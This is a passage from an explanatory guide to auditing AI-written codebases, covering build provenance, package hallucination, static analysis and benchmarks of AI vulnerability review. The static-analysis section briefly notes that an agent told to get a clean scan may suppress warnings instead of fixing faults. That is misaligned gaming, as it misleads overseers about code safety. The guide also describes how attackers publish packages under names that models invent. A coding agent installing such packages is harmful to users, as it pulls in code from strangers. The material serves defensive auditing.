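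The same tracing can be more useful inside one company. When the auditor finds a serious fault, `git blame` shows the commit that introduced it, and the commit may lead to a session log. The other changes from that session are worth reading early, because an agent that misunderstood something once may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

### From the source to the running program

Customers usually run a program built from the source code. A compiler translates the source into instructions for a processor, and build scripts add settings and third-party packages. Someone who controls these steps can change the program without changing the source that reviewers read. For example, part of the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils existed only in the released package. Records of who wrote each line of source don't cover such changes, so the auditor needs separate records of the build.

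A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Under the US government's 2021 minimum requirements, it should include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies on other components. The value of such lists became clear that December, when researchers disclosed a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component, and many companies did not know which of their products contained it. With a complete list, an auditor can look up the known vulnerabilities in every component. However, many tools build the list from the files in which programmers declare their packages, so they may miss part of a package that an agent copied straight into the source code.

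To establish how a program was built, an auditor needs a build attestation as well as a bill of materials. The attestation is a signed statement that ties a finished file to its source and build process. The in-toto framework supplies a common format that identifies each file by its hash. SLSA, a set of security levels that Google introduced in 2021, grades how far an auditor can rely on the attestation. At the first build level, an attestation exists but may be easy to forge. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build scripts. The third level matters most when agents write those scripts, because it prevents a faulty or malicious script from signing a false statement about the build.

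A valid attestation lets the auditor conclude that a particular service built this file from that commit, provided nobody has compromised the service. A reproducible build removes much of the need to trust the service. Developers set up the build so that the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file, which lets the auditor rebuild the program on a separate computer and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the program corresponds to the source, even if the company's own servers were compromised.

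A mismatch is harder to interpret because many builds include the current time or the name of a folder, either of which can change the hash. The auditor has to explain each difference before treating it as a sign of tampering. This work is feasible on a large scale. Debian, a free operating system, has made more than 90% of its packages reproducible, according to the project's tests.

### Could the compiler itself be dishonest?

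A matching rebuild can still contain a backdoor, because both builds may have used the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson described this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it translates. Because compilers usually translate their own source code, it can also insert the same behaviour into new versions of itself. The backdoor then persists even when the source code of both the compiler and the program is clean. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however much they check the source.

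David A. Wheeler showed that there is a check after all, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that *A* is the compiler under suspicion, *s* is its source code, and *T* is a second compiler from an independent source. The auditor first confirms that *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*. The test then has two steps:

$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s)$$

In the first step, *T* compiles *s* to produce a compiler, *B*. The bits of *B* will differ from those of *A* because *T* translates code in its own way, but *B* should behave as *s* specifies. In the second step, *B* compiles *s* to produce *C*. If *A* also behaves as *s* specifies, *A* and *B* must give the same output for the same input, so *C* should be identical to *A*.

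Wheeler's 2009 dissertation proves that this works under stated assumptions and applies it to real compilers, including the widely used GCC. *T* can have faults, as long as they don't affect this test. A match establishes that *A* corresponds to its source, so any remaining backdoor must be in *s*, where a reader could in principle find it.

This check is a low priority for an ordinary company. Its agents almost certainly used the same public compilers as everyone else, and a compromised one would threaten all software, not just the company's. Rebuilding the program from source on a clean computer takes much less work and rules out more likely problems.

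### Packages that agents invent or choose badly

Provenance also matters for the code that agents bring in from outside. Agents sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often this happened in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated by 16 models. Of all the packages that the samples called for, 19.7% did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts.

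Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are out of date. The repetition is more worrying, because an attacker can only exploit a name that models are likely to invent again. The security researcher Bar Lanyado demonstrated the risk in 2024 by publishing an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models often invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

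A coding agent is less likely to leave invented package names in its code than a model that only writes text, because it gets an error when it tries to install a package that does not exist and usually corrects itself. But if somebody has already published a package under the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no obvious reason to stop. Any invented names left in a finished codebase are therefore likely either to be in code that nobody has run or, more seriously, to refer to real packages published by strangers.

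Auditors can compare the date a package first appeared in a public registry with the date of the Git commit that added it as a dependency. If the package is newer than the commit, the agent probably named a package that didn't exist, and someone published it later. This doesn't prove malice, since the company may have started using its own package before publishing it.

Poor choices among real packages are more common and less dramatic. Agents working in separate sessions may add two packages that do the same job, or an agent may choose a package that its maintainer has abandoned. The auditor should check the lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the build installs, and often its hash. The list of packages the developers asked for is usually much shorter, because it leaves out the other packages that those depend on.

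### What provenance can and cannot settle

With good records, an auditor can trace a passage of code to a model and a session, and find the person responsible for it. The auditor can also test whether the audit covers everything by checking that each file in the released program comes from the source under examination or from a known package. A gap in the records is a reason to read that part of the code earlier, particularly if the rest of the codebase has complete records, but it is not itself a fault in the software.

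None of this establishes that the code is sound. A reproducible build reproduces every mistake in the source, and a signed attestation is equally valid for a program with a backdoor. Agent Trace is explicitly not meant for judging the quality of AI contributions. At Moonwell, the record showed who had approved the faulty price setting and which model the commit credited, but not that the price was wrong. Finding that kind of fault requires examining the code.

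## Scanning the whole codebase with static analysis

Static analysis, in which a program reads the source files without running them, is the quickest way to examine all the code. Some tools can scan 100,000 lines in a few minutes. They usually produce a long list of warnings, many of them wrong, and miss some of the most serious faults. How far an auditor can rely on the list depends on how the scanner works.

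### Matching patterns

The simplest method is to search the code as text, for example to find every place where a program reads data from a web request. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains that such a search also matches comments and harmless function names, and that someone must trace each result by hand. Early security scanners such as Flawfinder improved on this by splitting the code into names, numbers and symbols, as a compiler does. They could then ignore comments and compare the names with a list of dangerous functions.

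Later scanners also build a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code fit together, such as which values are passed to which function. A rule can then match something as specific as a database call whose command is not a fixed piece of text. Such rules work well when the fault is visible in one place, such as an application left in debugging mode, but less well when untrusted data enters in one place and does harm in another.

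### Following data to a dangerous operation

Suppose the online shop from the scoring example looks up a customer's orders like this:

```python
name = request.GET.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line takes a name from the web address, the second inserts it into a database command, and the third runs the command. Instead of a name, a visitor can type text that the database will treat as part of the command, and so get other customers' orders. This vulnerability is called SQL injection, after the language of the command. A scanner that uses taint tracking finds it in three steps:

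1. The scanner's rules list web requests as a source of untrusted data, so it marks `name` as tainted.
2. The second line builds `query` partly out of `name`, so the scanner marks `query` as tainted too.
3. The third line passes `query` to `execute`, which the rules list as a sink, meaning an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data. The scanner reports a vulnerability and shows the path from line 1 to line 3.

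The second step needs taint tracking because `query` is a new value, and ordinary data-flow analysis follows only values that stay the same, according to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*. The usual repair is to send the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats the name only as data. The scanner then reports nothing because the command is no longer tainted.

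Programmers can also pass the input through a sanitizer, a function that makes it safe. Scanners recognise the common ones, but a company's own sanitizer will cause false alarms until someone adds it to the rules. Agents working in separate sessions may have written several, so it is worth looking for them before the scan. Each one needs testing, since adding a faulty sanitizer to the rules hides real vulnerabilities.

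The scanner can lose track of data because it often cannot analyze library functions whose source code is unavailable, and because some programs decide only while running which function to call. Following data through a whole program also takes much more time and memory than following it within one function. Semgrep, a popular scanner, tracks data between functions only in its paid version, and between files only for some languages.

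Scanners also report unsafe data flows that don't exist. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that stores a visitor's input under one label and a fixed word under another, then retrieves the fixed word and uses it in a system command. This is safe, but two leading scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, warned about it because they did not track the two labels separately.

### Working out which inputs cause a failure

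Symbolic execution replaces an input with a symbol that can stand for any value, then follows each path through the code and collects the conditions for reaching it. Suppose the shop calculates a packing fee like this:

```python
if items > 10:
    fee = 600 / (items - 12)
```

Dividing by zero would crash the program. The tool writes *n* for the number of items and uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can hold together, to look for a value that satisfies

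$$n > 10 \quad \text{and} \quad n - 12 = 0$$

The value 12 satisfies both conditions, so the tool reports a possible crash and gives an order of 12 items as the input that causes it. If the condition in the first line were `items > 20`, no value would satisfy both, and the tool would discard that path without a warning.

The difficulty is the number of paths through the code. Each `if` can double it, so 30 independent `if` statements produce more than a billion paths, and a loop can produce an unlimited number. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) treats this "path explosion" as one of the method's main challenges. KLEE, one of the best-known tools, still struggles with large programs, according to *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025). LLVM's *Clang Static Analyzer* keeps its running time reasonable partly by limiting how much it checks,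 so it can miss faults. Full symbolic execution is therefore best kept for small, high-priority parts, such as the code that calculates refunds.

### How many vulnerabilities scanners find

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python web applications, totalling about 20,000 lines, that developers had made vulnerable on purpose for teaching and hacking competitions. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 traps that look dangerous but are safe. To get credit for a vulnerability, a scanner had to name the right file, an acceptable category of fault, and a line within ten of the correct one. Any report that matched no labelled vulnerability counted as a false alarm.

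Three of the scanners were rule-based and ran with their default settings. Ten were general AI models, which all received the same instructions and could open files, search the code and run commands. The other two were specialised systems that combine an AI model with a process designed for finding vulnerabilities. Pellew and Raza ranked all 15 by a score called F3. If *P* is the share of a scanner's reports that are correct and *R* is its recall, then

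$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R} \times 100$$

F3 gives recall nine times the weight of *P*, on the argument that a missed vulnerability can cost far more than a false alarm. F1, here also out of 100, weights them equally. These are nine of the results:

| Scanner | Type | Recall | False discovery rate | F1 | F3 | Cost per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised | 80.9% | 61.2% | 52.4 | 73.0 | $25 |
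| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 49.8% | 21.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 | $83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 49.1% | 22.6% | 60.1 | 51.0 | $136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | General model | 45.0% | 31.7% | 54.3 | 46.6 | $11 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General model | 26.3% | 7.3% | 41.0 | 28.4 | $84 |
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 17.5% | 79.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 | Varies |
| Snyk Code | Rule-based | 16.7% | 71.8% | 21.0 | 17.4 | Varies |
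| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialised | 7.7% | 39.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 | $125 |
| SonarQube | Rule-based | 6.5% | 38.9% | 11.8 | 7.1 | Varies |

Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, whose scanner came first. They disclose this and have published their labels, scoring code and raw results for others to check. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of score, and Kolega.Dev drops to sixth place under F1. Its results imply about 860 false alarms in 20,000 lines, against about 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the same rates, a million lines would produce roughly 43,000 false alarms from Kolega.Dev and 4,600 from Sonnet. The true numbers could be quite different in ordinary code, but an auditor without the staff to check tens of thousands of warnings may be better off with Sonnet. The costs are not quite comparable, since Kolega.Dev's is a list price and the models' figures are the cost of the text they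 processed.

The general models did much better than the rule-based scanners. For example, they found 95% of the SQL injections, while the rule-based scanners found 32%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the free version of Semgrep does not follow data between functions, and the models had probably seen some of these public applications in training. But *SastBench* (2026) notes that rule-based scanners tend to be better at finding planted flaws than real ones, so the test may have overstated their performance too.

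These recall figures shouldn't be applied to an unread codebase, because the benchmark's applications are small, were all written by people, and contain about one vulnerability every 30 lines. Newer models have also come out since. *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* (Hasan), a later post from Kolega, the company that made the benchmark, reports 58% recall for GPT-5.5 and 19% for Semgrep. It also reports 95% for a newer Kolega product, which is weak evidence because the company was testing its own scanner on its own benchmark.

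Two of the scanners with poorer results didn't check everything. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 19 of the 26 applications, and the scoring treated the other seven as if it had found nothing there. The SecLab agent, which GitHub's security researchers developed, examines only three to five kinds of threat in each codebase. An empty list of warnings can therefore mean that the scanner didn't check for a fault, so an auditor should confirm which files it finished and which faults it looked for.

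### When a small model replaces the scanner

In June 2026, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* They built an agent that ran on a gaming laptop and tested it with three free models (gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5) against Bandit, a rule-based scanner for Python, on three open-source programs totalling 101,816 lines.

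Bandit took less than a minute per program, while the agent took between one and four hours. The agent never found more than 25% of the medium- and high-severity problems that Bandit reported, and it often gave file names or line numbers that did not exist. In the paper's table, between 14% and 89% of the agent's additional reports were false alarms, depending on the model and program, although the range in the text is 49% to 90%.

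The low recall is less informative than it looks. Yohn and colleagues treated Bandit's reports as the correct answers, so the agent got no credit for real faults that Bandit had missed, and it did flag a few plausible ones. The 25% recall means the agent found one of four problems in a habit-tracking app. For Yum, a tool that installs software on Linux, Bandit reported no medium- or high-severity problems, so the recall of zero is meaningless. The result for Fail2ban, a security program, is more reliable because Bandit reported 37 such problems and the agent found at most 3% of them.

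The agent also read one file at a time and used old, small models. The study is therefore good evidence against replacing a scanner with a small model on a laptop, but it provides little evidence about the stronger models in RealVuln, which could search the whole codebase.

### Sorting the warnings

Triage, which means deciding which warnings are true and which of those matter, can take far longer than the scan. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on 79 versions of real Java projects and got 3,426 warnings. Sorting a sample of 50, mostly by hand, took about 20 hours, or 24 minutes per warning, and 31 were false. At that pace, the whole list would take one person about eight months.

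*Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) tested whether an AI model could do this work. The study scanned code that accompanied 1,388 security research papers and produced 132,431 warnings. A manual review of 250 warnings, five from each of the 50 most widespread types, found that 138 (55.2%) were false. Another 102 concerned risky habits that no outsider could exploit in the code's current use. The remaining ten had a plausible route for an attacker.

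The same warning could fall into either group. Loading a file in Python's "pickle" format can run code hidden in the file. One research tool loaded such files from a place where other research groups might put them, which was a real risk. Another contained the same unsafe loading code but never called it. A rule that checks only for the loading code would flag both tools in the same way.

Rani's system, called SAFE, gives a model the warning and the code and has it classify the warning. In one mode, the model answers in a single pass from the files it receives. In the other, it can search the repository and open more files before answering. The test used the 250 reviewed warnings:

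| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single pass | 81.5% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy, searching the repository | 94.4% | 88.8% | 59.6% |
| Relevant warnings dismissed, single pass | 15.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Relevant warnings dismissed, searching | 8.1% | 22.3% | 20.5% |
| Cost per warning, single pass | $0.093 | $0.144 | $0.022 |
| Cost per warning, searching | $0.229 | $0.186 | $0.026 |

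In one case, searching helped GPT-5.6 correctly assess a warning about a build script that downloaded an outside component without pinning its version. In a single pass, the model classified this as bad practice. When it could read the rest of the script, it found that earlier steps had placed secret signing keys in the same working folder, where a malicious version of the component could steal them.

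GPT-5.6's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points because it became much better at recognising false warnings, but it also dismissed four times as many relevant ones, about 25 of 112 instead of 6. Most of those concerned bad coding habits rather than attacks, so the damage may be limited. Still, an auditor choosing a model for triage should check what share of relevant warnings it dismisses before looking at its accuracy. GLM-5.2's accuracy of 59.6% is barely better than the 55.2% it would have scored by calling every warning false.

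Xiong and Zhang found a similar trade-off on a set of 2,740 small Java test programs. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 cut this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities. It dismissed only about 1% of the SQL injections, which can be confirmed by tracing the data, but 84.5% of the weak hashing cases, which require knowledge of which methods are outdated.

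In a smaller test on 50 warnings from C and C++ projects, the agent recognised 95.5% of the false ones, while the same model answering in a single pass recognised 36.4%. Giving the single-pass model all the files that the agent had opened made no difference, so the gain apparently came from following the evidence from one file to the next. Weaker models don't necessarily benefit from working as agents. DeepSeek Chat did worse that way because it moved from checking the given warning to looking for other problems in the same file.

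The losses from scanning and triage multiply. If a scanner has recall *r* and triage wrongly dismisses a share *d* of its true warnings, the recall of the two together is

$$r(1 - d)$$

If a scanner finds half the vulnerabilities and triage dismisses 22% of those, the auditor is left with 39% of the total. Xiong and Zhang therefore advise against letting a model delete warnings automatically. An auditor can instead use the model's verdicts to decide which warnings to read first, and check a random sample of the dismissed ones, with a larger sample for subjects such as encryption. *QASecClaw* (2026), another triage system, keeps every warning in a batch if the model crashes or gives an unreadable answer.

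Sorting all 132,431 of Rani's warnings with the most accurate set-up would cost about $30,000. Doing this by hand, at 24 minutes per warning, would take about 53,000 hours, or more than 25 years of one person's work.

### Missing permission checks and wrong business logic

Suppose the shop shows invoices with this code:

```python
number = request.GET.get("invoice")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s", [number])
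```

This code sends the invoice number separately from the SQL command, so SQL injection is impossible and a taint rule will not flag it. But if nothing else checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, anyone can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the web address. The same code would be correct for a public price list, and a general rule cannot distinguish these cases because the difference depends on the shop's policy.

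Business logic errors are hard to find for the same reason. At Moonwell, for example, the software read a valid number in the wrong unit.

AI models have an advantage here because they can infer what a piece of code is for. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) uses missing ownership checks as its leading test for this reason. It also reports that models do better when they have static analysis results to work with, though Semgrep sells that combination. ProjectDiscovery's *Inside the benchmark* is closer to the audits discussed here because it tested scanners on three applications built with AI coding tools, for banking, healthcare and insurance. Claude Code and the company's own product, Neo, found many serious faults that traditional scanners missed. Both companies have an interest in these results, but the results are what one would expect given how the rules work.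 The next section, on AI reviewers, covers a more independent comparison, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026).

Rules can still help if the codebase has a convention. If every function that returns customer data is supposed to call `check_owner`, the auditor can write a rule that lists the functions that don't. This is harder if agents used different conventions in different sessions, but finding out how many conventions exist is useful in itself.

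### Why it makes sense to scan first

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for running a rule-based scanner first. It takes little effort and covers every file in the languages it supports, including low-priority files that nobody plans to read. It can also count constructs that deserve a closer look, as with the unsafe blocks in Bun's port, which has its own section. Once the auditor has found a fault by any method, they can write a new rule to search the rest of the codebase for the same mistake.

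A rule-based scanner should also give the same warnings each time it checks the same code with the same version, rules and settings, whereas an AI model's answers may vary between runs. If the auditor records the version and rules, someone else can check the scan, and running it again after the repairs shows which warnings have gone.

Before the first scan, the auditor should turn off any suppressions, which are comments or settings that tell a scanner to ignore a warning. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of suppressions no longer suppressed anything, because the code around them had changed, though they could still hide a future vulnerability. Suppressions in agent-written code are also suspect because an agent told to get a clean scan can add one instead of fixing the fault.

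## Reviewing the code with AI models

In RealVuln's small teaching applications, general AI models found several times as many vulnerabilities as rule-based scanners. A company's codebase may be a hundred times larger, and results there depend a good deal on how the auditor organises the review, especially on how reported vulnerabilities are checked before anyone accepts them.

### How a review proceeds

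No model can usefully read a million lines in one go, so auditors give the work to agents. Like coding agents, these act, look at the result and then choose the next step, a loop that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe. A review of a whole codebase puts that loop inside a longer procedure. Suppose the auditor of the online shop wants to know whether customers can see each other's invoices:

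1. A model maps the codebase. It records what the shop does, who uses it, what needs protection and where outsiders can reach it.
2. A program divides the code into files or functions and ranks them, so that the function that shows invoices comes long before the one that displays the logo.
3. A model reads each piece and writes down its suspicions. Here it notes that nothing in the invoice function checks who owns the invoice.
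4. The model collects context from other files. If the code that calls the function has already checked the owner, the suspicion is wrong.
5. A second reviewer or a test checks what remains. A test could log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice.
6. The system merges duplicates and writes a report, ideally with the steps that reproduce the fault.

Commercial products work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that traces data across files. For each finding, the tool gives the model's confidence, the severity, the likely impact and a way to reproduce it.

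The third step should flag too many possible faults rather than too few, because later steps can discard a false one but cannot recover a fault that no model flagged. Ranking the list can also cause real faults to be missed. If the budget runs out partway down, nobody examines the rest, and the final report may look as complete as if everything had been checked.

### Eleven tools on full-size projects

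*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* is the most thorough comparison of such reviews on real software. It covers five specialised systems, whose developers set in advance what the model has to work out and in what order. It also covers two general coding agents (Codex running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four rule-based analysers.

The researchers first ran the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. These were of eight types, including memory leaks, null pointers and path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files outside the permitted folder. They then ran the tools on current versions of 24 active projects or parts of projects, ranging from 1,700 to six million lines and including pieces of the Linux kernel. The second test could measure only the share of reports that were false.

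| Tool | Type | Known vulnerabilities found | False reports, C/C++ projects | False reports, Java projects | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 192 of 265 (72%) | 74% | 82% | $9.67 |
| Codex | General agent | 165 of 265 (62%) | 9% | 32% | $5.38 |
| INFERROI | Specialised | 33 of 50 (66%) | – | 96% | $12.99 |
| IRIS | Specialised | 33 of 105 (31%) | – | 79% | $2.02 |
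| LLMDFA | Specialised | 1 of 39 (3%) | – | 100% | $58.29 |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 2 of 110 (2%) | 95% | – | $85.15 |
| KNighter | Specialised | 0 of 110 | 96% | – | $2.36 |
| SpotBugs | Rule-based | 23 of 155 (15%) | – | 86% | No model cost |
| CodeQL | Rule-based | 37 of 265 (14%) | 86% | 77% | No model cost |
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 7 of 215 (3%) | 100% | 93% | No model cost |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Rule-based | 0 of 110 | 86% | – | No model cost |

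The denominators differ because most tools handle only some of the languages and fault types. The specialised systems in the table all ran on GPT-5.4. Replacing their original models with this newer one barely changed how many vulnerabilities they found, and IRIS found fewer (33 instead of 43). Codex found 66 of the 110 C and C++ vulnerabilities and RepoAudit found two with the same model, so a fixed procedure can evidently keep a good model from finding vulnerabilities it could otherwise find.

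Of the two general agents, Claude Code made 131 reports across the 24 live projects, 103 of them false, while Codex made 44, nine of them false. Codex therefore found 35 apparently real faults to Claude Code's 28, although Claude Code had done better on the known vulnerabilities. Codex also made about 32 searches and other tool calls per report, compared with about 21 for Claude Code. The researchers think this extra checking helps explain Codex's lower share of false reports.

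Codex also judged which reports were true, including its own, which is a weakness. People checked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94% of them. They took up to five true and five false verdicts for each tool on each project, enough to include all 44 of Codex's own reports, so they should have noticed any serious favouritism. The recall figures may be too high because the models could have seen these public vulnerabilities in training, although the researchers found no sign of this in the session logs. The researchers also ran each set-up only once.

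### What the agents missed

Most of the missed C and C++ vulnerabilities involved functions that large projects write to wrap common operations. The agents either didn't recognise these functions or didn't examine every place that uses them. This accounts for 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities that Codex missed and 40 of the 45 that Claude Code missed. For example, one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines allocates memory through a function called `nlmsg_new`, and an error path in the file returns without releasing that memory. Both agents searched the file for functions that allocate memory but overlooked `nlmsg_new`, so they missed the leak.

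The researchers then gave four tools a list of each project's own functions for obtaining and releasing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks:

| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

This may be the study's most useful result for an auditor, because the mapping step can produce the list and every later tool can use it. Unlike the researchers' lists, an auditor's first attempt won't be complete.

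Tools often made false reports because they stopped tracing the code too early. Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that returns after an error without releasing its memory, but the function's caller releases it. In the text editor Vim, a model combined two versions of a function that belong to different operating systems and can never run in the same program. In 63% of 5,896 false reports, the tool treated a harmless operation as dangerous, and in 15% it did not follow the code far enough. But these percentages mostly describe the tools that made the most false reports. IRIS, running on its original model, produced almost a third of the total.

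### Why RepoAudit cost 68 times as much as its developers reported

In 2025, RepoAudit's developers reported an average cost of $2.54 per project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured $172.77 with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The $85.15 in the table is the cost with GPT-5.4.)

Part of the gap comes from the most expensive project, which cost $1,247.66. If the average covers all nine C and C++ projects, that one accounts for about 80% of the total, but the other eight still average about $38, 15 times the original figure.

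The rest probably comes from how RepoAudit works. It starts at every point in the code where a certain kind of bug could begin, and a model follows the possible paths from each point through other functions. The cost depends on the number of starting points and the length of the paths, and both can grow quickly in a large project. One of the nine, the part of Linux that contains network drivers, has 3.9 million lines. The researchers also set no limit on time or spending. RepoAudit's developers confirmed to them that the current version can be expensive on large projects, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

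An average price per project is therefore a poor basis for a budget. An auditor would do better to run the tool on a few parts of the codebase, see how the cost grows with size, and set a spending limit before starting on the rest.

### Looking for missing permission checks

None of the eight fault types in that study covers a missing permission check. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, built a system to find such logic faults in C and C++ programs. Their example comes from libvirt, a tool for managing virtual machines that gives some users read-only access. The function that sets how long libvirt waits for a machine to reply lacked the check that rejects these users, so one of them could set the time to zero and disrupt the service. Every line of the function is correct, so a reader notices the omission only by knowing that similar functions have the check.

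Antaeus first discards functions whose names and surroundings have nothing to do with security. A model then ranks the rest from a compressed list of each function's signature and the functions it calls. Across 35 codebases and two types of fault, this reduced 186,859 functions to 6,112 without discarding any of the 35 known vulnerable ones. For each remaining function, a model is given the code, the definitions it relies on and a summary of the whole project, and must identify every sensitive operation and the conditions that would make it safe.

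If a condition appears unmet, Antaeus compares the operation with similar ones elsewhere in the project:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{similar operations with the same unmet condition}}{\text{all similar operations}}$$

When coverage is high and there are enough similar operations to compare, Antaeus treats the omission as the project's normal practice and drops the report. This removed a quarter of the false reports and none of the correct ones. But this filtering could go badly wrong in a codebase nobody has read. If agents left out the ownership check in every function that shows customer data, coverage would be 100% and the system would discard the most serious finding of the audit. An auditor using such a method should at least look through the discarded groups.

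With Claude Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 20 of the 35 vulnerabilities at least once in three runs. The same model working as an ordinary agent found five, or 13 when given the ranked list of functions. Without the project summary, Antaeus found 11, which supports the idea that a reviewer can't see these faults without knowing what the program is for.

Armillotta and colleagues estimate that the model cost for Antaeus was about $530, or $27 per vulnerability found, compared with $58 for the ordinary agent. But Antaeus also made 1,732 reports that matched no known vulnerability, about 87 for each one it found. A few of those may be real faults that nobody has documented. Xiong and Zhang took 24 minutes per warning when they sorted scanner warnings by hand. At that pace, an auditor would spend about 35 hours checking unmatched reports for each vulnerability found. Armillotta and colleagues expect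 AI to make triage much cheaper, but until it does, the auditor's time will cost far more than the computing.

### Making the program prove the fault

In June 2025, the German consultancy Security Research Labs said that about 80% of findings from AI code review were false. That rate has not fallen everywhere as models have improved. In the project-scale study, 79% of Claude Code's reports were false. The more important change is that some systems now report a suspected problem only after confirming it in a running program.

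*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to find memory faults in C and C++ code. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads every source file several times from different angles and lists up to five suspected faults per file. The system removes duplicates and ranks the rest. For each of the most promising suspects, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gets five attempts to build an input that triggers the fault. The program runs on that input with a sanitizer, a tool that reports misuse of memory as it happens. If the sanitizer reports a fault, Revelio runs the input again in a fresh process, so that an old crash or a misread log isn't counted as a success.

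The inputs also have to enter through one of the project's existing test programs, which stand in for what an outsider can reach. Without that rule, an agent could "prove" a fault by calling an internal function in a way no real user can.

Hou and colleagues tested Revelio on seven randomly chosen open-source projects of 25,000 to 911,000 lines. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing all seven continuously for five to eight years. Revelio found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers fixed ten within about two weeks, and the other nine are in three projects whose maintainers had not yet responded. The median cost was $42 per project, and the median time was 65 minutes. Testing all seven cost about $300, or $16 per vulnerability.

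One of the 19 bugs had been in OpenEXR, a library for image files, for ten years. The library reads a list of names in which each entry starts with a one- or two-byte number, but it never checks that the entry is long enough to contain that number. Random inputs rarely reach that line because they have to pass several checks first. A scanner could flag the unchecked access, but it would also flag many similar, harmless ones. Revelio's model identified the conditions a file had to satisfy to trigger the bug and built such a file.

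Hou and colleagues also tested the systems on 100 more projects, each with one known vulnerability. To save money, they showed each system only the file that contained the vulnerability. Revelio confirmed 175 faults in those files, including many besides the known vulnerabilities, while Claude Code found 55 and Codex found 39.

Hou and colleagues report no false positives, which follows almost directly from the design, because the system reports only what it can reproduce. Not every report matters, though. They left out 16 crashes caused by null pointers, since maintainers rarely treat those as security problems, and they judge about half of the 19 to be of low severity. The method also needs a mechanical sign of failure. A sanitizer can't check which customer owns an invoice, so for a logic fault somebody has to write a test that states the rule, and a flawed rule makes the result unreliable.

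### What the strongest models have found in widely used software

The largest public record of AI code review comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Some partners used it to review their own code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in Firefox 148. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

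Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. The May figures for reporting and patching come from Openwall's copy (2026), and the November figures come from Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the projects | 97 | 629 |

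About 12% of the reported vulnerabilities (629) had a fix by November, up from 6% in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the record damning. Cornelißen traces the difference to definitions. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every case where a project published a fix, whether or not it replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has some interest in a harsh verdict, but it is right that far more vulnerabilities have been found than fixed.

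Open-source maintainers are often volunteers with little time, so a low number of fixes doesn't show that the findings are false. Anthropic has better evidence from outside security firms, which checked 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Cornelißen points out that the firms checked only about 17% of the total, and that "valid" includes duplicates and problems that the maintainers decline to fix.

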